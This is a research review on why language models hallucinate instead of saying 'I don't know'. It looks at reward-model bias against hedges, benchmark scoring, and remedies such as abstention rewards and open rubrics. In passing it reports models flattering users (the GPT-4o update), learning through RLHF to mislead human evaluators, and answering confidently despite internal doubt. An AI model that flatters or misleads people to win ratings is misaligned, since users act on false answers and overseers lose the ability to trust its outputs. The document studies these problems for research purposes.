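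Purchasing data fit the idea that some buyers pay for reliability, but they don't prove it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* examined business and developer use of models through Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, and no single model dominated across uses. Some buyers of closed models therefore probably value something that the intelligence score leaves out, which could be reliability, speed, privacy, technical support or a familiar brand.

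Studies of consumers are no more specific. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found that Arena voters differ mainly in which stylistic features they prefer, such as length, tone and formatting. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues, covers users' experiences with moderation in consumer AI products, so any complaints it records are about rules rather than missing knowledge.

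No company or research group appears to have published data from 2026 on how knowledge abstentions affect retention, complaints or purchases. Chatbot companies could find out by making a system abstain more readily for a random group of users and counting how many still use it months later. Kireyev points out that a similar test of policy refusals raises ethical problems, because the company would have to deliberately comply with risky requests. A test of "I don't know" would mostly avoid this problem, since the system would abstain on more of the ordinary questions it was likely to get wrong.

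## Do human ratings train systems to guess?

A company can respond to users' reactions before any of them leave, by training the next version of its chatbot on their ratings. If raters mark down "I don't know", a model trained on those ratings might learn to guess. For this to happen, raters have to penalize expressions of doubt, the reward model has to learn that penalty, and the language model has to abstain less as a result. There is good evidence that reward models penalize doubt, but much less that training on ratings reduces abstention.

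### When guessing pays

Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of *c* in training, a wrong answer *w* and an abstention *a*. A model with a probability *p* of being right earns *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average if it answers. That is more than *a* when

*p* > (*a* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

as long as correct answers earn more than wrong ones. The table applies the formula to four sets of rewards.

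| Rewards | Correct | Wrong | Abstention | Guess if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A point for a right answer, minus a point for a wrong one | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| A point for a right answer, nothing otherwise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| User satisfaction, abstentions without a reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | −227% |
| User satisfaction, abstentions with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | −138% |

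The last two rows use the average ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected when the system abstained on two of 18 questions. The thresholds are negative because participants rated abstentions below hallucinations, so a model that maximized these ratings would always answer. Higher ratings for correct answers wouldn't change this. For the model to abstain whenever it was less than 50% sure, participants would have to rate a bare abstention about 3.37 instead of 1.23.

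This is an extrapolation, because nobody trained a model on these ratings. The ratings came from paid online participants, who scored one reply at a time and did not know which answers were false. A company's raters may have instructions to value honesty and may check facts, and they usually compare two replies instead of scoring one.

Comparisons can still encourage guessing, even if raters mostly prefer an abstention to an error. A reward model normally learns to score replies so that, if a share *q* of raters choose the first of two replies, its score minus the other's is ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)). Suppose 90% choose a correct answer over an abstention, and 60% choose an abstention over a wrong answer. The differences in score are then about 2.20 and 0.41, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 0.41 / (2.20 + 0.41), or about 16%. A model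 trained on these comparisons would guess even when it was probably wrong, because raters prefer correct answers to abstentions much more strongly than they prefer abstentions to errors.

### Do raters reject hedged replies?

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues searched for hedges in four collections of comparisons used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so raters chose about 47% of the texts that contained hedges.

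Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", did only slightly better than hedges. They appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones, so raters chose texts containing them about 48% of the time. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty.

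Even this conclusion may be too strong, because the hedged replies may also have been less accurate. When the researchers asked nine older models to answer exam questions and say how sure they were, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject hedged replies more often. To show a bias against the hedge itself, researchers would have to give raters the same answer with and without it. The analysis also counted hedges, not abstentions, so it doesn't show how often raters rejected "I don't know".

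### Reward models penalize doubt more clearly

The reward model trained on these collections strongly favoured plain answers. Zhou and colleagues had it score different ways of starting an answer to questions about capital cities. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If the scores have their usual meaning, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged answers implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

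That preference is far stronger than the one the raters showed. The replies in this test were very short, so the model had little to judge besides the opening words. But the result suggests that a slight tendency in the data can become a large penalty in the reward. Expressions of certainty also scored low, so the pressure was towards saying nothing about certainty. In the quiz about capitals, people relied on such plain answers almost as much as on confident ones.

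In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models, in which one reply is known to be better. They added a random confidence score to each reply, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of a reply differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even if the reply was the worse one in its pair. When the worse reply had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the models rated the worse reply higher much more often than without the scores.

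In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models score ordinary hedges. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and academic subjects. A good reward model should score a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

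All five models preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, when they should have done the reverse. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. Training a language model with these rewards would therefore favor unhedged answers, whether or not they were right.

One of the five was the older reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The other four were close to the best available on a standard benchmark, so the problem is not limited to outdated models. However, three of those four came from the same training process and may share its flaws.

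None of these tests compared a wrong answer with a bare "I don't know". A reward model that penalizes hedges might well penalize abstentions more, since they express doubt without giving an answer. But it might have learned from other comparisons that declining to answer is sometimes right. So far, the evidence for pressure to sound sure is stronger than the evidence for pressure to answer every question.

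### What happens to the trained model?

Models seem to express more certainty after RLHF. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from different stages of training. The base models, which had learned only to predict text, hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. A version of GPT-3 that had learned from example replies but not from ratings still hedged more often than it expressed certainty, which suggests that RLHF caused the change. The researchers did not train the models, so the versions may also have differed in other ways.

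Leng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The models gave a range of scores before preference training and mostly scores near 10 after it.

The paper's results are mixed on whether this made the models less calibrated, although it says that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration. For one of the two models, Llama3-8B, the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell in nine of twelve comparisons. For the other, Mistral-7B, it mostly rose, but usually by less than one percentage point. Higher accuracy can explain part of the improvement in Llama3-8B, because an overconfident model becomes better calibrated if it gets more answers right without becoming more confident.

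In ordinary RLHF, the training prompts didn't ask for confidence scores, so the reward model had none to reward. Leng and colleagues also trained a version of Llama3-8B with a request for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, which gives a better test of whether the reward model's bias carries over. They needed this version as a comparison for two remedies, which are in the last two rows of the table. The results are for direct answers to the common-sense questions.

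| Training of Llama3-8B | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Error if it always claimed 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 20.8 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 17.3 | 23.6 |
| RLHF with confidence scores in training | 77.5% | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| The same, with a retrained reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 | 22.9 |
| RLHF with rewards adjusted for confidence | 77.0% | 4.6 | 23.0 |

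The last column is the share of wrong answers. In the third row it almost equals the calibration error, as expected from a model that reports certainty on nearly every question. So when the biased reward model could reward high confidence, Llama3-8B seems to have learned to report it whether or not its answers were right. The same happened on several other sets of questions, though the effect was weaker for Mistral-7B. This is probably the best evidence that a bias in the reward model changes the language model, but it concerns confidence scores, not abstentions.

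The evidence on abstention itself, however, suggests that training on preferences makes models more likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. For most kinds of unanswerable question, the models abstained more often after learning from example replies, and more often still after training on preferences. They abstained less after the final stage, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and other tasks that a computer can check. The pattern was similar for a larger version.

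This is hard to reconcile with the idea that preferences generally discourage admissions of ignorance. The benchmark counts caveats as abstentions, so a penalty on hedging should have lowered the score. But one series of models is too little evidence to answer the question, and its preference training did not use a separate reward model. Preference data can also come from sources other than people, and may include examples in which the better reply is an abstention.

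The drop in the final stage fits the second row of the table of rewards. If a correct answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, an abstention can never score higher than a guess. *AbstentionBench* suggests that the clear-cut reward for correctness caused the drop, though it did not test this by changing the reward. It also found that two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often than the models they came from on questions they should have declined.

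Training can make a model overconfident even without rewards or ratings. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found that models trained to imitate example answers to questions about dates went from too cautious to too confident, even when the training was supposed to teach abstention. Reinforcement learning then made them more honest on easier questions but led them to avoid abstaining on harder ones. A company whose model guesses therefore can't assume that human ratings are the cause.

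Researchers could test this more directly by training several copies of one model on comparisons that treat abstentions differently, then counting how often each copy declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

### User feedback and the flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to roll the update back on 28 April, days after its release.

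The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said such feedback can favour agreeable replies. It believed the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It did not test specifically for flattery before the release.

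In this documented case, OpenAI used user feedback in training, which probably made a widely used model worse. But the problem was flattery, and OpenAI did not report that the model guessed more or abstained less. The update also changed several other things, including how the model used memory and recent data, and the company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

The case also shows that user satisfaction is only one of several signals in training. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and compliance with its own rules among the others. Whether guessing pays then depends on the weights. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, and that each point of satisfaction on a five-point scale adds *k*. With the ratings for bare abstentions from Nahar and colleagues, the threshold becomes

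(1 − 1.75*k*) / (2 + 0.77*k*).

| Weight on satisfaction (*k*) | Guess if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.57 or more | 0% |

In this example, satisfaction can have a large effect without being the main part of the reward. The weights are invented because the company did not publish its own.

Guessing might also be harder to notice than flattery. Users can often see that a chatbot is praising a bad idea, but they may give a thumbs-up to a false answer because they don't know it is false. Before the withdrawal, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, not to block releases. Afterwards, the company said that hallucination and other behaviour problems could be reasons to stop a release. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which might favour honest abstentions if users find out about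 errors later.

### Correcting the reward model

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedges without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, its internal activity, and calculates the score from that list. The researchers changed this list in three steps:

1. They recorded the model's activity for the same answers with and without a hedge.
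2. They subtracted the average without hedges from the average with hedges, which gave a direction in the model's activity that represents hedging.
3. For each new reply, they removed the part of the activity that lay along this direction before the model calculated the score.

The corrected activity is **h** − *α*(**p** · **h**)**p**, where **h** is the original activity and **p** is the direction, scaled to length 1. The number *α* sets the strength of the correction, and a value of 1 removes the direction completely.

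After the correction, all five models scored hedged wrong answers more favourably and were better at identifying correct answers that had a hedge. When a model had already ranked the right answer above the wrong one, it still scored plain answers higher than hedged ones, but when it had ranked them wrongly, it scored hedged answers higher. Average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

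In a related test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether a reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions it got right. They removed directions for these labels rather than for the hedge. In the table, 1 would mean a perfect correlation and 0 would mean none.

| Reward model | No correction | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1 | *α* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
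| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A full correction doubled the correlation for the first model but reduced it by more than half for two others, apparently because it removed a signal for stated confidence that contained useful information about whether the answer was right. Developers would need to choose the correction's strength separately for each reward model.

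Overcorrection is a risk. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers, penalized long answers instead. Similarly, too strong a correction for hedging could train a chatbot to say "I'm not sure" about everything. The researchers did not train any language models with the corrected rewards, so it is unknown whether the correction would produce better hedges or more abstentions.

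Leng and colleagues did train language models with their two remedies. The first retrains the reward model on replies with confidence scores, so that it prefers high confidence in replies that raters chose and low confidence in those they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training. It removes the confidence statement, scores the rest of the reply, and compares that score with a running average. The adjusted reward is

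score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5),

with confidence between 0 and 1. If a reply scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. If it scores one point below average, the effects are reversed.

As the earlier table shows, these remedies cut Llama3-8B's calibration error on common-sense questions from 22.2 points to 12.1 and 4.6, with almost no loss of accuracy. Scores on two general tests of chatbot quality also stayed close to those of ordinary RLHF.

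But better calibration did not make the model much better at telling which answers were wrong. With the second remedy, it stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 58% of the time, compared with 59% before RLHF and 50% for guessing. A model with this ability could report that about a quarter of its answers are wrong, but it would be poor at choosing which questions to decline. The model improved more on some other sets of questions.

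Both remedies also treat a reply as good if raters, or a reward model that imitates them, would like it. If raters believe a plausible hallucination, training will teach the model to be confident about it.

### Rewarding "I don't know" directly

Developers can avoid this problem on questions with known answers by checking the answers and setting the reward for abstaining themselves. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) studies training with separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −*λ* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *λ* / (1 + *λ*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

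A small change in the reward for abstaining can greatly change how often a model answers wrongly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with a small model and medical exam questions. With a reward of −0.5 for "I don't know", the model answered 39% of the questions correctly and 58% wrongly, and abstained on 3%. With a reward of −0.25, it still got 39% right but abstained on 21%, which leaves 40% wrong. Higher rewards for abstaining could make the model too reluctant to answer.

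The reward alone was not enough, because the model rarely said "I don't know" and reinforcement learning can strengthen a reply only if the model sometimes produces it. The researchers therefore first trained the model on examples in which they had replaced 30% of the correct answers, chosen at random, with an abstention. Choosing the examples according to what the model knew worked less well, probably because the model then abstained too often, about 60% of the time, and did not recover.

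*Abstain-R1* (2026) also used a dedicated reward, to train a model with only 3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). On unanswerable questions, the model matched or outperformed much larger models that had only standard training. These results suggest that developers can teach models to abstain by rewarding abstention. They are weaker evidence about everyday conversations, where there is often no answer key and developers have to rely more on ratings.

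### Would it help if raters checked the facts?

Fact-checking should lower the ratings of wrong answers, but raters would have to catch most errors to remove the advantage of guessing. Suppose raters give 1 out of 5 to every error they catch, and otherwise rate replies as participants did in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. The table shows how many errors they would have to catch before abstaining could ever get higher ratings than guessing, and the threshold if they caught them all.

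| | Errors that raters must catch | Threshold if they catch every error |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions without a reason | 88% | 8% |
| Abstentions with a reason | 54% | 33% |

Even with perfect fact-checking, systems would have a strong incentive to guess if raters still gave unexplained abstentions almost the lowest score. Guidelines would also have to tell raters to score an honest abstention well above an error. The comparison suggests giving a reason could help too, though in the experiment reasons clearly raised satisfaction only when abstentions were rare.

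A model's answers may also become harder to check as training continues. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. With a reward designed for the question-answering task, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, although the model had not improved at the task. With a general-purpose reward, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. People accepted wrong answers as correct more often, and after training with the task-specific reward, they were more often completely confident when they did so.

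The study did not test professional fact-checkers, who might do better with more time and reliable sources. But it shows that a company can't assume raters will keep catching the same share of errors, because training favours the errors they miss. Models trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often when they were wrong, so better checks during training could reduce the problem.

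## How much of the pressure to guess comes from benchmarks rather than users?

Developers also train and compare their models with automatic tests. A program or another language model checks each answer against a key, so the score doesn't depend on whether anyone liked the reply. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that most influential tests reward guessing and that this helps explain why models still hallucinate. If so, models might guess even if users were happy to hear "I don't know". The paper, published in Nature, develops the argument of OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucination, and three of its four authors work or have worked for OpenAI.

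### What a guess is worth

Most tests report accuracy, so an abstention scores the same as an error and a guess can never score lower than abstaining. In OpenAI's example, a model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while one that answers "I don't know" is certain to get no credit.

Imagine that System A gets 70 answers right and 30 wrong, while System B gets 65 right and 10 wrong. System A ranks higher on right answers alone, but a penalty for errors can put System B ahead. As in training, if each error loses *L* points, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *L* / (1 + *L*).

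| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Guess if the chance of being right is above | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 65 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 55 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 35 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | −25 |

With a penalty of 9, both systems would do better to decline every question.

Even without a penalty for wrong answers, the expected gain from guessing over abstaining is only the chance of being right, or about 0.003 points for a stranger's birthday. Nahar and colleagues' participants, by contrast, rated hallucinations 1.76 points above bare abstentions. Accuracy scoring therefore best explains guesses that have a fair chance of being right. Users' ratings, if developers train on them, give a model a much stronger incentive to invent Maria Keller's phone number. As OpenAI points out, though, a small advantage can still add up over thousands of test questions.

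Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model trained only to predict text will get some facts wrong even if its training data contain no errors. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions unless later training teaches it to abstain.

### Ten influential tests

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four leaderboards popular in 2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine included multiple-choice science exams, mathematics problems, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from dozens of fields.

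The tenth, WildBench, gives "I don't know" only minimal credit. Language models grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score below a hallucination, much as it did with Nahar and colleagues' participants. WildBench's scale reflects an idea of what users find helpful, so the pressure from benchmarks is not always separate from the pressure from users.

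Some of the other nine tests are weak evidence about factual guessing. IFEval, for example, asks for things like a summary of more than 300 words without commas, so a model has little reason to answer "I don't know". The survey also covers only the leaderboards that attract the most attention, not every test that developers use. The organisation behind one of the four leaderboards has another test in which "I don't know" is often the right answer, but it appears on a separate safety leaderboard.

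Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration as well as accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration does not measure hallucination, since a model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

### A check that cuts errors and accuracy

A developer who adopts a method for reducing hallucinations may have to accept a lower accuracy score. Kalai and colleagues tested this with four models that were among the best available at the start of 2026 and the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI published in 2024. Their method had three steps:

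1. The model answered the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judged whether the two answers agreed.
3. If they agreed, the system gave the first answer. If not, it said "I don't know".

The table shows the results without and with this check. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
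|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every right answer it removed. Most users who act on the answers would probably accept that tradeoff, but a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would leave the check out.

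The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimize for benchmark scores throughout a model's development, including when they choose data and training methods. That is plausible, because companies advertise these scores, but the paper gives no example of a company rejecting a way to reduce hallucinations because it lowered accuracy. The check also needs three calls to the model instead of one, which is another reason not to use it.

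### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A prompt might explain that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. The same threshold applies if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and an abstention earns 0.

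The researchers repeated the experiment with the rule stated. The table gives right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions.

| Model | Rule unstated, no check | Rule unstated, with check | Rule stated, no check | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

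Stating the rule raised all four scores even without the check. Grok 4 gained 20 points, about as much as it gained from the check when the rule was not stated. Some of the models' guessing was therefore a default that could change when the penalty for an error was stated.

The check also raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty. Kalai and colleagues conclude that under open rubrics the check improves scores at every penalty, including zero. But at zero penalty they used a different check, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. That result shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, but not that a developer can make a model abstain more without losing right answers.

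The models also remained overconfident under stricter rules. When the prompt set the penalty at 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. A model that overestimates its chance of being right can still guess too often when the prompt states the penalty, so better incentives in the prompt are not enough to correct the problem.

### The model that abstained on half the questions

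Accuracy scores can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. In its 2025 post, OpenAI compared GPT-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 22% and 24%, but GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong.

Kalai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison, with and without an instruction to make a best guess.

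| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong, no instruction | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained, no instruction | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right, told to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong, told to guess | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Abstained, told to guess | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The older model has higher ordinary accuracy, but the newer one scores 1.6 points higher when both have to guess. The newer model has slightly more knowledge, and its ordinary accuracy was lower only because it abstained more often.

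GPT-5-mini also seems to have mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When it had to guess, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9 points. If the instruction to guess didn't change its other answers much, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with about 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

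OpenAI released this model even though it looked slightly less accurate than its predecessor in the comparison. The release fits the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Kalai and colleagues summarize the document as ranking a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study ranked a wrong answer above no answer.

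The Model Spec's ranking does not determine how confident a model should be before it guesses. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, an abstention can be worth anything in between, so guessing whenever the chance of being right is above 5% is as consistent with the ranking as guessing only when it is above 95%. Kalai and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, call the ranking vague.

### Training for right answers

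Scoring affects a model most directly when the score is the reward in training. In *AbstentionBench*, the Tülu 3 models abstained less after training that rewarded checkable answers, and so did two other models after extra training in reasoning.

Some of the test's questions are mathematics problems from which the researchers removed the necessary facts. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and then solved the problem. Letting one of the two models reason longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but no more likely to abstain, and less likely on one set of problems. The models expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final replies. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In these cases the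 models apparently had some indication that something was wrong but answered anyway, as one would expect if training had rewarded only answers.

The evidence has gaps, though. The two reasoning models learned mainly by imitating other models' worked solutions, so any effect of rewards on them was indirect. The Tülu models also became much worse at declining questions with missing context while training on example replies, before any training with rewards. The researchers think those examples may have included too few such questions. Leaving examples of when to decline out of the training data could therefore be enough to create a model that guesses.

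### Have developers raised abstention anyway?

Some recent models decline far more often than the ones they replaced. The hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience* is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean half of all its answers are wrong. The table converts the figures for two pairs of models into approximate shares of all questions. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and the company's reports on GPT-6 Astra (2026) and Claude Fable 5 (2026).

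| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or answered in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | 50% | 8% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 63% | 19% | 18% |

Google's newer model gave 5 points fewer right answers than its predecessor and about 14 points fewer wrong ones, so it would rank below its predecessor on accuracy. OpenAI's newer model gave half as many wrong answers as its predecessor and gained 4 points of accuracy, which suggests that a model can reduce its errors and raise its accuracy at once if it also learns more.

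Google then partly reversed course. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon answered 58% of the revised questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* correctly, 10 points more than Argon, but had a hallucination rate of 11%, up from Argon's 4%. Carbon abstained on about 37% of the questions, compared with about 50% for Argon. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the first version of the test, so rates from the two versions are not comparable.

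Anthropic moved in the other direction with Claude Opus 5. According to the news site The Decoder, it answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Its net score still improved by 7 points. The later Opus 5.5 also has a hallucination rate of 50%. That rate and its net score of 48 imply that it abstained on about 17% of the revised questions.

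So at least two large developers have raised abstention despite the ratings users give it, though not steadily, and a third has lowered it in one release. We can't tell why from these figures. Google and OpenAI may care about honesty, sell to businesses that check answers, or want a better score on this test. They may also not expect ordinary users to notice, since the test questions are hard and the models had no tools, whereas a chatbot that can search the web would have to say "I don't know" less often. Google at first offered both Argon and Carbon only to selected users. OpenAI and Google released newer models in November 2026.

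### A scoreboard that penalizes guessing

If benchmarks cause guessing, benchmarks that penalize errors should reduce it. Kalai and colleagues think that separate hallucination tests have little influence and that the main scoreboards have to change. One prominent scoreboard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, already gives some credit for restraint. Its October 2026 version gives *AA-Omniscience* 15% of the total weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

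If the index adds the two parts in these proportions, System A earns 7.0 of the 15 points and System B about 10.1. But this rule can reward a system for declining a question it would have got right. A never abstains, so all of its 30 failures are wrong answers and its hallucination rate is 100%. If A declined one such question, it would lose 0.10 points for accuracy but gain about 0.16 for its lower hallucination rate. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones avoids this problem, because declining a question the system would have got right always lowers the score.

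The reward for not guessing also makes up only a twentieth of the index. Most of the rest measures coding, science and office work, so a developer might reasonably spend more effort on those.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Hedges offer one way to separate the influence of tests from that of users. A test that checks only the final answer normally gives "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912" the same mark as "It was 1912", so accuracy scoring discourages abstentions but not hedges. Reward models, however, penalize hedges heavily. A model that answered everything but often admitted doubt would suggest that tests had more influence, while ratings would be the likelier influence if it declined some questions but sounded sure of all its answers.

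The Tülu models abstained less after training on checkable answers but not after training on preferences, while training with a biased reward model made Llama3-8B sound certain. So tests may be more to blame for models that answer too many questions, and ratings for models that sound too sure. But this evidence comes from very few models, and no experiment has varied both influences.

Such an experiment would need at least four copies of one model:

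| | Ratings that put a wrong answer above an abstention | Ratings that put an abstention above a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
| Reward for right answers, penalty for errors | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |

The researchers would count how often each copy declined questions it would have got wrong, and how often it declined ones it would have got right. If copies 1 and 2 guessed about equally often and copies 3 and 4 guessed much less, the tests would be the main cause. If copies 2 and 4 guessed less than copies 1 and 3, the ratings would be the main cause. The answer would depend partly on each signal's weight in training, so the researchers would need to use weights close to those of a real company.

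Even this experiment would miss any effect benchmarks have on which version of a model is released. Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between finished versions, and a version that abstains more may never reach the public. Only a company's internal records could show how often that happens, and whether accuracy scores or test users' reactions were the reason.

### What new scoring rules would leave unchanged

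A benchmark can penalize errors because it has an answer key. A user who is given a false phone number usually has nothing to check it against, and will prefer it to no answer. If the company trains its model on that user's ratings, they will still reward guessing even after the benchmark is reformed.

Open rubrics are also limited because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state how confident a system should be before it answers. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty and guess otherwise. It would do well on every open-rubric test and still invent phone numbers in ordinary conversation. One instruction changed GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63.2% to 1.5%, so behaviour with a stated penalty can clearly differ from behaviour without one. To measure what users experience, a test must also include questions with no stated rule and penalize errors on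 them.

A developer can outweigh users' preferences in training by penalizing errors more heavily. In the earlier example that combined a reward for correctness with user satisfaction, a weight of 0.5 on satisfaction lowered the threshold for guessing from 50% to 5%. To restore it to 50%, the developer would have to raise the penalty for an error from 1 point to about 3.1. The model would then abstain when the developer wants it to, but users who never learned which answers were false would still rate it lower than a model that guessed.
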